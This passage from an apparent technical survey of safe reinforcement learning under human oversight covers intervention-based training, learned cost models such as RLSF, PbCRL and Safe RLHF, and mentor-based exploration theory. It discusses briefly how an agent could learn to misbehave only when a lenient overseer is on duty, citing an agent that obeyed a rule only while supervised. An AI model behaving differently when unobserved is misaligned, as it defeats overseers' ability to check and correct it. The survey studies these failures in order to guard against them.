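Simulated overseers allow a cleaner test because researchers can set exactly how unreliable the overseers are. Pronovost and colleagues delayed stops by a fixed number of steps and, in separate tests, added random false alarms or misses. They compared RLIF with RIFT, which keeps the agent close to a prior policy.

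| Error in the stops | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| None (two separate tests) | 62% and 66% | 99% and 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False alarms in 80% of episodes | 47% | 92% |
| False alarms in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |
| Misses on 80% of steps that called for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses on 99% of steps that called for a stop | 20% | 95% |

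RLIF's results varied so much between runs that its margins of error reached 27 percentage points, so the small rises and falls mean little, but the collapse with long delays is too large to be chance.

Misses do less harm to RIFT than false alarms. If the overseer misses a proportion m of the steps where it should stop the agent, the average penalty on those steps shrinks from 1 to 1 − m, but it still applies to the right actions. A false alarm ends the episode, so the agent also can't learn from the steps that would have followed, and if it rarely reaches the ground, it gets little practice at landing.

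However, the two error rates aren't directly comparable, because misses are counted per step and false alarms per episode. An overseer who misses 99% of rule-breaking steps still has a 63% chance of stopping an agent that breaks the rule for 100 steps in a row. If a landing takes 300 steps, a 99% chance of a false alarm per episode means only about a 1.5% chance per step.

RIFT also withstands misses because the prior policy normally has very little influence (ω = 0.001). In the corridors, missing 99% of the stops for sliding loads has the same effect as multiplying ω by 100. With that many misses, a RIFT robot with ω = 0.001 would take A on 17% of trips, as it did with a perfect overseer and ω = 0.1. With ω = 0.1 and the same misses, it would take A on 59%, almost as often as the prior policy did.

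These delays were constant, unlike those of the operators who watched the videos. The overseer's misses were independent from one step to the next, so it had many chances to notice a long mistake, whereas a person who has left the room misses every step of it.

### Impatience that looks like danger

Operators also intervene when a robot is making no progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this in tasks that involved no particular danger. In *UniIntervene*, which presents the predecessor of UniIntervene++, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that most of the human effort in this kind of training goes into attempts that are "not unsafe yet fail to progress".

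In experiments with HIL-SERL, people controlled the arm for 28.7% of training steps when it was learning to pick up an eggplant and 49.8% when it was learning to fold a towel. Folding a towel is hardly more dangerous than picking up an eggplant, but it requires many more corrections, which suggests that people often intervened for reasons other than safety. This evidence is indirect, since the figures don't record why the operators stepped in.

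UniIntervene automates these interventions by watching for stalled progress. It estimates how far the robot has got with its task on a scale from 0 to 1, called V, and calculates

risk = (1 − V) × the sum over the last 8 steps of 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − the gain in V i steps ago)

The program converts this risk into a score between 0 and 1 and takes over at 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 0. It therefore steps in when recent progress averages less than 0.005 per step, with the latest steps counting most. At that rate, a task would take 200 steps. The program then looks up a similar situation in its memory and steers the arm towards a more promising position that followed it.

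The formula does not measure harm. A robot could make excellent progress while swinging towards somebody's head, so a person still has to watch for danger. Even so, the program replaced a large share of the human interventions on five real tasks.

| Method | Average success | Steps controlled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with a program that predicts failures | 77% | 24.6% |
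| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts per task, so the 7-point lead over HIL-SERL could partly be chance. The drop in human control is much larger and fits the claim that operators had mostly been dealing with stalled attempts.

When Lin and colleagues used UniIntervene++ for towel folding, people controlled none of the training steps, compared with 76.57% under HIL-SERL. Once software handles the routine corrections, people step in mainly for safety, so a human takeover is better evidence of danger.

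But there are then very few examples to learn from. The USB task took about 18,000 steps, of which people controlled 0.96%, or roughly 170. These amount to fewer distinct examples, because consecutive steps of one takeover are nearly identical. The overseer in Pong needed 120 examples of a single, very simple danger.

### What the correction was for

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats an intervention as a preference that can reflect both safety and the demands of the task. When a person takes over, the program stores their action as preferred and the robot's proposed action as rejected. It then trains the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one.

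The strength of this pull depends on the situation. The program compares the estimated future reward of the person's action with that of the action the robot would take now, and sets the target strength to

1 / (1 + e^−(difference))

If the robot's choice looks just as good as the person's, the strength is 0.5, and it falls as the robot's choice becomes better. Since the only reward is 1 for success, the difference in value between the two choices should usually lie between −1 and 1, so the target for the strength ranges from about 0.27 to 0.73. Advice from a person who stepped in needlessly therefore has less influence, but still has some. Where nobody has intervened, training pushes the strength towards zero.

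Mo and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks. In one, the robot had to press a bell from above, because pressing from the side could knock it over.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI, which partly imitates corrections | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HACO, which uses no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |

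The poor results for HACO again suggest that interventions alone aren't enough to learn a whole task. In the sandbag task, the operator normally moved the arm close to a path that would complete the task. The researchers also tested a version in which the operator only moved it away from unsafe areas. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and SILRI's from 66% to 30%. Purely protective corrections are less useful for learning the task, particularly for a method that imitates them.

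Operators may also stop the robot when there is no danger. Suppose an operator gets impatient because corridor B is slow and stops the robot there on 40% of trips. Each stop makes sense as feedback about speed, but is misleading as feedback about danger. With q = 0.5 and P = 10, 40% is above the 37.5% at which the robot switches to corridor A, where it spills loads. GAINS wouldn't distinguish these stops from stops for danger, because it gives every intervention the same penalty.

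### Noise that more data removes

If an operator is early about as often as late, the penalties spread over the steps around the mistake but remain centred on it. With enough interventions, the agent can still learn when the mistake happens. If the operator always reacts a second late, collecting more interventions only reinforces the agent's error about the timing. Measuring the delay and shifting the penalty back by that amount corrects this.

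The effect of random misses depends on how frequent they are. With P = 10 and q = 0.5, a trip through A brings either 10 or −10. The average of 100 trips will typically be within about 1 point of the true value of 0, so the robot can tell that B, at 6, is better. If the overseer catches only 10% of trips, the average approaches 8, and more data makes the robot more confident that A is the right choice. Averaging evens out random variation in the stops, but it doesn't correct for the stops that operators miss, including all those for a hazard they don't recognise.

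A robot can also learn to respond to each operator separately rather than to their average. Suppose two people share the work equally, and one stops 90% of trips through A while the other stops 10%. With P = 10, corridor A is worth −8 on the strict operator's shifts and 8 on the lenient operator's. If the robot can't tell them apart, A's value averages 0 and the robot chooses B. If its camera shows who is on duty, it can learn to use A whenever the lenient operator is watching. Similarly, the agent built by Leike and colleagues had a reason to avoid a forbidden tile only when its supervisor was present.

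Predicting the whole distribution of returns doesn't reveal this disagreement either. Over both shifts, trips through A bring 10 half the time and −10 the other half, exactly as they would under one operator who misses every second trip. To tell the two cases apart, designers need to record who was on duty. They could also give operators one button for danger and another for slow progress, and attach a different penalty to each.

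## Cost functions learned from human judgements

People can judge recordings of an agent's behaviour, and a model can learn to predict a cost from their judgements. A constrained algorithm, such as PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, then keeps that cost within a limit. The people judging can take as long as they like, whereas an operator who stops a robot has to react in time, and the algorithm then has to work out which action prompted the stop. Nobody has to list every danger in advance. But the recordings show things that have already happened, so the judgements don't prevent accidents while the agent is learning.

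### Labels on whole recordings

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, consider problems where designers know the reward and the cost limit but not the cost function. For a self-driving car, travel time is easy to measure, while a formula for aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking is hard to write. Their method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), alternates between two stages:

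1. The agent acts under its current policy. The program cuts some of the recordings into segments, and a rater labels each segment safe or unsafe.
2. A neural network learns from the labels which actions in which states are unsafe and gives them a cost of 1. Everything else costs 0. The agent then improves its policy using the reward and these costs.

Chirra and colleagues require raters to label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. They chose this rule because they expected labels to be less consistent if raters counted violations or went by overall impression.

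If a segment lasts a whole episode, the label doesn't show which moment was dangerous. One way to find out is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these probabilities to predict the label. Training becomes unstable for long segments because the product can be tiny even when every step is probably safe. If each of 500 steps has an estimated 99% chance of being safe, the product is only 0.7%.

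RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment. With enough data, the network's estimate for an action in a given state approaches

probability of being safe = (appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments)

and the cost is 1 if this is below one half. If the rater makes no mistakes, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1. A safe step can get the wrong cost if it often appears in the same segments as unsafe ones.

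Suppose the corridor robot makes ten trips a day and a rater calls a day unsafe if any load spills. If the robot takes corridor A with probability p, the chance that a trip through corridor B falls on a safe day is (1 − 0.2p)⁹, because none of the other nine trips can end in a spill. At p = 0.5 this is 39%, so most trips through B fall on unsafe days and RLSF gives B a cost of 1, although nothing ever spills there. RLSF gives B a cost of 0 only if p is below about 0.37. Labelling each trip separately would remove the error but require ten times as many labels.

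These errors can make RLSF overestimate the cost of a policy but not underestimate it, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. The proof assumes that the rater's labels are correct and cover every state the agent can reach. In practice, a neural network has to estimate the cost of states that no rater has seen.

### Choosing what to show the rater

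An agent produces far more recordings than anyone can watch, so RLSF groups similar states and shows the rater only recordings with enough states from groups the rater hasn't seen. The number of such recordings falls during training, so the designers don't have to fix a schedule in advance. In one comparison, this rule selected about 1,950 recordings and worked better than choosing 2,000 at random or the 2,000 the network was least certain about.

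Chirra and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the rule and found that the network was indeed less accurate on unfamiliar recordings.

### Results against a known cost

To measure how much is lost by learning the cost, Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with a version of PPO that uses a Lagrange multiplier and was trained on the true cost. The table shows the share of steps that broke the rule in the circle and walking tasks, where the limit was zero, and the total cost per episode in the other tasks.

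| Task (limit) | Steps per label | Reward, true cost | Reward, learned cost | Violations or cost, true | Violations or cost, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle (0) | 500 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car, circle (0) | 500 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Two-legged walker (0) | 1,000 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Point, reach goals (40) | 1 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Point, push a box (35) | 1 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

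In seven of 11 tasks, RLSF earned on average roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best run with the true cost. This comparison is harsh on RLSF because it uses the average of six RLSF runs rather than the best one.

Labelling long segments worked where the rule concerned the agent's position or speed. In the goal and pushing tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so Chirra and colleagues labelled every step separately. They did the same in three driving scenarios because a beginner drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe.

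Labelling single steps takes a lot of human time. In the goal task, RLSF used labels for every step of 7,892 recordings of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 7.9 million labels. At the 0.1 seconds per label that Xu and colleagues reported for their overseers, the labelling would take about 220 hours. The circle task with the Point robot needed only 890 labels, though the rater would have had to watch 500 steps for each.

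A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human labellers would make mistakes.

A learned cost function can also transfer to a different robot. The researchers learned one with the Point robot, leaving out information about the robot's own body, and used it to train the four-legged Doggo without further labels. In the goal task, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3 with the transferred cost function, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 with the true one. The cost limit was 40. This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that safety requirements can transfer between tasks, at least when only the robot changes.

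### When nobody knows the limit

RLSF still needs the cost limit, which a rater may find hard to state. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that designers don't know the cost, the limit or the number of constraints, and have only recordings labelled safe or unsafe.

Their first idea was to learn a cost for each step and a limit on the total cost. But adding the same amount to the total and the limit leaves every prediction unchanged, so many different combinations of costs and limits fit the labels. They instead estimate the probability that the recording is still safe after each step. A step's score is this probability divided by the probability after the previous step. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.38, the step scores 0.4, while a step that leaves the probability unchanged scores 1.

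The designers then choose what share of episodes should be safe, for example 90%. The method turns this into an ordinary cost limit by using −ln(score) as the cost. The bad step has a cost of 0.92, and the limit is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Ignoring discounting, the agent can therefore take such a step in about one episode in nine. Because scores can't exceed 1, later good behaviour never makes up for earlier harm. Low and Kumar report results close to those of an agent that knew the true constraint, again with labels from a script.

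### Comparing two recordings

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, ask for more information about each recording. The rater sees two, says which is safer, and labels each one safe or unsafe. Their method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), learns a total cost C for each recording. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between pairs:

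probability that the rater finds recording 1 safer = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

If the costs are equal, the probability is 50%. If recording 1 costs 2 less than recording 2, it is 88%.

Comparisons depend only on differences between costs, so they can't determine the limit on their own. PbCRL gets the limit from the safety labels by treating "safe" as a comparison with an imaginary recording that lies exactly on the limit and has a learned cost of 0. The agent therefore has to keep its average learned cost at or below 0, whatever units the true cost had.

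Li and colleagues argue that the standard model can rank every recording correctly and still let the agent break the limit. Suppose four recordings have true costs of 10, 10, 10 and 90, and the limit is 20. Their average cost is 30, which is above the limit. A model that assigns them −1, −1, −1 and 2.5 ranks them correctly and correctly labels the last one unsafe. But the average of the assigned costs is −0.125, so the agent appears to be within its limit. Li and colleagues expect such lopsided costs in robotics because one collision often leads to more.

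The remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. During training, the model must assign unsafe recordings a cost above a value δ instead of just above 0. If this raises the last cost from 2.5 to 3.5, the average becomes 0.125 and the violation is detected. While the agent trains, the program adjusts δ so that the share of recordings the model classifies as unsafe matches the share that raters label unsafe. Another part of the training objective favors widely spread costs, which give the agent a clearer signal about what to change.

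Each method could ask 20,000 questions. The table gives the reward followed by the true cost, averaged over five runs.

| Task (limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push a box (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Press buttons (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

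The standard model led to violations in all three tasks, even though the agents stayed within the limit the model had learned. Yet in the button task its predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for PbCRL. Accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent trained on a cost model will be safe.

RLSF's low scores don't contradict its earlier results. In the goal task, Chirra and colleagues had labelled single steps and allowed a cost of 40. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's caution here to labels on long segments. Chirra and colleagues had also found that longer segments made RLSF overestimate costs and perform much worse in the goal task.

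PbCRL's results depend on the dead zone, δ. In the goal task, an initial δ of 0.1 led to a cost of 27.5, well over the limit, while an initial δ of 2 led to a cost of 16.5 and a slightly lower reward. Adjusting δ later apparently didn't make up for a bad starting value.

This test also differs from a real application. A program with access to the true cost answered all the questions in the robot and driving tasks. It answered 18,000 of the 20,000 questions before training began, and those questions were about recordings of an agent that had been trained on the true cost. Designers who need to learn a cost from people wouldn't have such an agent.

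Li and colleagues assume that raters are consistent, but they also tested what happens when some answers are wrong. In the goal task, they measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions; a smaller distance is better.

| Wrong answers | PbCRL | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

With 10% of answers wrong, PbCRL was still closer to the truth than the standard model was with all answers correct. At 30%, its advantage had disappeared. The paper doesn't report whether agents trained on these noisy costs stayed within the cost limit.

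### Stops and demonstrations as evidence

People can also reveal a constraint by stopping the agent, without labelling anything. *Learning constraints from human stop-feedback in reinforcement learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) uses this signal. According to Chirra and colleagues, a person ends the episode when the agent is about to do something unsafe. The method assumes that the person reacts in time and stops the agent only for danger, but robot operators often don't.

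Methods that learn from demonstrations instead infer a constraint when an expert keeps passing up a higher reward. If an expert always takes corridor B for 6 points when corridor A gives 10, the algorithm infers that A is off limits, although the expert may simply never have tried A. Low and Kumar point out that these methods need demonstrations that are both safe and as rewarding as possible, while real datasets often include clumsy and unsafe ones. Chirra and colleagues add that an expert may be unable to demonstrate a task for a robot whose body works differently from a human's.

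### A harmlessness cost for language models

Learned costs suit language models because nobody can write a formula for a harmful answer. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime may be more helpful than a refusal, but it is also more harmful, so the rater has to decide which matters more.

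Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small model even then, in three rounds:

1. The model writes three to six responses to each prompt.
2. Raters label each response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from violence and privacy violations to misinformation and controversial topics.
3. The raters rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
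4. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
5. The language model trains to earn a high reward within a limit on the average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier.

From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training data.

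As in PbCRL, a cost of 0 marks the boundary between safe and harmful. Li and colleagues took their standard model from this method.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two. Unlike the costs in Safety Gym, learned costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset a harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 average −3.

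On prompts chosen to test safety, raters judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gains imply that people would prefer it to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Many of the test prompts were written for the 14 categories or came from the researchers' attacks, so neither harm rate is an estimate for everyday use. The method also covered only single questions and answers.

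The researchers also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results.

### What later work changed

Several successors replace the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate reward and cost models but adds a test after training. The model passes only if the test shows with high confidence that its cost is within the limit, which guards against a model that met the limit by luck. The experiments covered three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

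Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of a new model's costs with that of a reference model, because an average can hide rare catastrophes. The new model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost level. If the reference model never exceeds a cost of 10, a new model that reaches 15 in one response out of ten fails, however safe its other responses are. The standard is relative, so a new model could meet it and still be harmful if the reference model is harmful.

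*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model's use of comparisons, which push up the cost of the more harmful response in each pair even if both are safe. A response that raters labelled safe can end up with a cost above 0. The paper also reports that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. Such a model might penalise an answer about how to kill a frozen computer program. The paper's proposed replacement learns only from absolute safety labels and matches human judgements about 92% of the time.

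The same paper replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. Fixed penalties sent the corridor robot to one extreme or the other, but this does not happen if the penalty applies only to average cost above the limit. Any penalty above 20 per unit of excess then makes p = 0.25 the best policy.

Other work reduces the computation this method needs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which takes a lot of memory and computing power, and proposes an alternative that needs less of both. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates each response.

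Li and colleagues also tried PbCRL on a language model with a billion parameters. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the PbCRL model's answers beat the original model's on harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons, while Safe RLHF's did so in 76.5%. On helpfulness, the two methods were almost equal, at 80.7% and 79.4%. A version trained only to be helpful still won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in this data than a robot's speed and safety do. Li and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

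### When raters disagree

In Dai and colleagues' study, raters agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall ranking. Part of the inconsistency in ordinary feedback therefore comes from asking people to weigh both qualities at once.

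But 66.53% is still low, since two people guessing between two answers would agree half the time. Different situations could produce this figure. The raters might split about 79 to 21 on every pair, or they might be unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, the raters share no view of harm that a model could learn from most pairs.

Dai and colleagues also screened the raters. About 200 people applied through a local company, and the researchers kept the 70 whose answers matched their own at least 90% of the time. They later rejected batches in which fewer than 90% of the sampled judgements met their standard. Two people who each match the same answer key on 90% of items must agree on at least 80%, so these checks probably measured something looser than independent agreement on the rankings. Whatever the checks measured, the cost model learned the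 researchers' notion of harm as well as the raters'. Dai and colleagues gave this risk as one reason for not requiring full agreement.

Training then turns the remaining disagreement into a single number. Suppose 40% of raters consider a kind of joke harmful and 60% don't. A cost model trained only on these labels fits them best with a cost of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. The joke counts as safe, and its negative cost can offset some of the cost of harmful responses elsewhere. If the company had hired a slightly different group of raters and the shares were reversed, the cost would be about 0.4 and the same joke would count as harmful. RLSF goes further and rounds to the majority, so a hazard that 40% of raters see in a single step gets a cost of 0.

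Combining all raters' judgements into a single cost loses the difference between a response that everyone finds slightly doubtful and one that a minority finds seriously harmful. Designers could preserve this difference by training a separate cost model for each group of raters and limiting each cost, though it might be impossible to satisfy all the limits at once.

### Hazards that nobody listed

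A learned cost can cover hazards that a written one leaves out. A rater who sees the corridor robot smash the glass display in corridor B can label that trip unsafe, even if no one had thought of glass beforehand. The cost model may then also respond to a mirror or a glass door if it looks similar to the display.

In the robot experiments, scripts generated the labels from a written cost function. The experiments therefore test whether a method can recover a known rule, not how well it learns from human judgements. In Safe RLHF, people labelled the responses using a list of 14 harm categories. A response with a harm outside the list would count as safe under this scheme, although a rater might still rank it lower for harmlessness.

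A cost model can also be wrong about behaviour unlike anything in its training data, and the agent's choices determine which errors last. Chirra and colleagues explain that if the model underestimates the cost of some behaviour, the agent tends to adopt it, so raters see it and can correct the model. If the model overestimates the cost, the agent avoids the behaviour and the error remains. For example, if the model wrongly assigns a high cost to corridor B, the agent will stop using it, and raters will have no uneventful trips to label that could correct the error. When the researchers kept only the most recent labels, their agents became too cautious. The researchers attribute this to the feedback loop and to the model forgetting earlier labels.

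People must keep labelling during training to correct a cost model's dangerous errors. Li and colleagues tested a version of PbCRL that never updated its cost model after the agent began training. Its cost was 22.7 in the goal task, where the limit was 20, and 37.5 in the pushing task, where the limit was 35. The full version, which used the final 2,000 questions (a tenth of the total) to update the cost model during training, stayed within both limits, with costs of 18.5 and 34.9.

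Evaluation can also hide such errors when it uses the same cost model as training. Dai and colleagues released their cost model, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used it both to train new language models and to measure how harmless they were. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, a language model can learn to produce it and still get a good safety score. Dai and colleagues also had people label their own finished model's responses, which can reveal harm that the cost model misses.

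## Asking for help before unfamiliar actions: what can be proved

A rater who sees a robot smash a glass display can label that trip unsafe, but by then the glass is broken. If even the first accident is irreparable, the agent has to know about the danger before experiencing it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why no algorithm can guarantee avoiding irreversible mistakes without help. An agent has two actions, a and b. In one possible world, a earns 1 point per step, while b leads to a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. In another, the effects of a and b are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in when it chooses its first action, so every rule for that choice risks trapping it in at least one of them.

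If the agent can't count on recovering from every mistake or on a fresh start in each episode, it needs information from somewhere else.

### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that never get a reset and can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every one of these environments, the following gap shrinks to zero over time:

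(best possible future reward from its present position) − (its own expected future reward from there)

This standard is lenient. Even an agent that has fallen down a lift shaft meets it, because no policy could do better from that position.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard is dangerous. They assume that the real environment never offers near-maximal rewards forever. For any event, the agent then either causes it sooner or later or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", since a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. The argument goes as follows:

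1. Suppose the agent has rolled down a certain staircase only a few times, or never.
2. In one possible environment, everything so far has been the same as in the real one, but the next roll down the staircase brings maximal rewards forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this out.
3. An agent that becomes optimal in every environment must do so in that one too, so it can't avoid the staircase forever. After it tries again, the same argument applies to the next attempt.
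4. The agent therefore keeps trying. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

The proof applies to any way of exploring, however cautious, that leads to optimality in every environment, but it doesn't show how soon the agent will be destroyed.

An agent can avoid this by giving up that goal. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it pays 0 forever. Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns about 99% probability to that action paying 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is worth at most 0.455 on a scale where the first action is worth 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a better reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

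### A mentor who does the exploring

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It assigns a probability to every possible environment and to every policy the mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much these beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs.

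Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. Its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn from the same position.

The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid with traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control in 6.7% of steps and earned more than its mentor. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

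But Mentee can still destroy itself. Only its exploration is safe, and an action it believes is best may be fatal. This wouldn't violate the guarantee, because a Mentee in a trap only has to do as well as the mentor would from the same trap.

Cohen and colleagues prefer the blocking scheme of Saunders and colleagues when a person can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, because it interferes less with the agent. A mentor is more useful when people avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. For example, an experienced technician might follow a safe routine for years without knowing which other switch sequences would start a fire.

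### An advisor who is safe but not skilled

Kosoy proves a stronger guarantee for a simpler setting, with a finite number of states, actions and possible worlds. The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces what the agent can achieve in the long run.
- The advisor takes a long-term optimal action with a probability greater than some small number ε.

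Suppose corridor A now has an open lift shaft, corridor B is safe and gives a reward of 6, and waiting gives 0. An advisor who uses B on half of trips and waits on the rest meets both conditions. An agent that always followed this advisor would average a reward of 3 per trip. Kosoy's agent can learn that B and waiting are both safe and then choose B every time.

The agent starts with a list of N possible worlds, each specifying how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. It picks a world at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that world for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action in every world still on the list. If so, the action is safe; otherwise, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does.

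The agent also drops any world whose probability falls below a threshold η, because it might otherwise have to keep asking about remote possibilities. This creates a small risk of dropping the true world. With N worlds, that risk is at most η(N − 1), which is 1% for 11 worlds and a threshold of 0.001.

The guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent plans, roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on lost reward, as a share of the maximum, shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls by a factor of 10 and the number of delegations rises by a factor of 10, so the agent delegates 1,000 times less often per step. The bound also grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of possible worlds, so 100 times as many worlds make it at least 1,000 times larger.

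### Advice for similar situations

A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't learn separately about every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor's action for situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most

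L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. They call this "local generalization". The agent's regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose a robot carries acid in an open tank, and a single spill is irreparable. It must choose between two corridors according to how full the tank is, from 0 to 1. The correct corridor varies with no pattern across 10,000 narrow bands of this range. With L = 1, a wrong choice adds an average of only 0.0025 percentage points to the risk of a spill. But if the robot makes a million trips and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 90% of the bands. Its chance of never spilling acid is then about 1 in 77,000, even if the mentor never spills any. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps becomes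 almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known family of policies simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor sends every tank below a certain level through corridor A and fuller tanks through corridor B. The robot knows that the mentor has a rule of this kind but doesn't know the level. For a million trips with evenly spread tank levels, the method works as follows:

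- On one trip in ten, chosen at random, the robot asks the mentor. It then gives less weight to the possible switching levels that disagree with the answer.
- On other trips, it picks a switching level according to these weights and proposes the corresponding corridor. It asks for help if the mentor's recorded answers don't include that corridor for a tank within 0.0001 of the current level.

If we leave out constants and logarithms, the robot asks about 100,000 questions at random and another 10,000 about unfamiliar tanks. It makes a different choice from the mentor on about 100 trips. Each of these adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of a spill, because the mentor made the same choice for a nearly identical tank. Over the million trips, the robot's chance of avoiding a spill is therefore at most about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, or one percentage point, lower than the mentor's.

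The detailed bound includes the omitted logarithms, which multiply this figure by about 127. Even with a constant of 1, the bound is then above 1 and guarantees nothing. It falls to about 0.05 after a trillion trips.

The number of questions also rises steeply with the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The next table again leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measurements per situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to reduce this share to 10% |
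|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 2 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 5 | 53% | 10²² |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² |

The method therefore shows that an agent can in principle become independent of its mentor, but the mentor of a camera-equipped robot would still have to watch it almost constantly.

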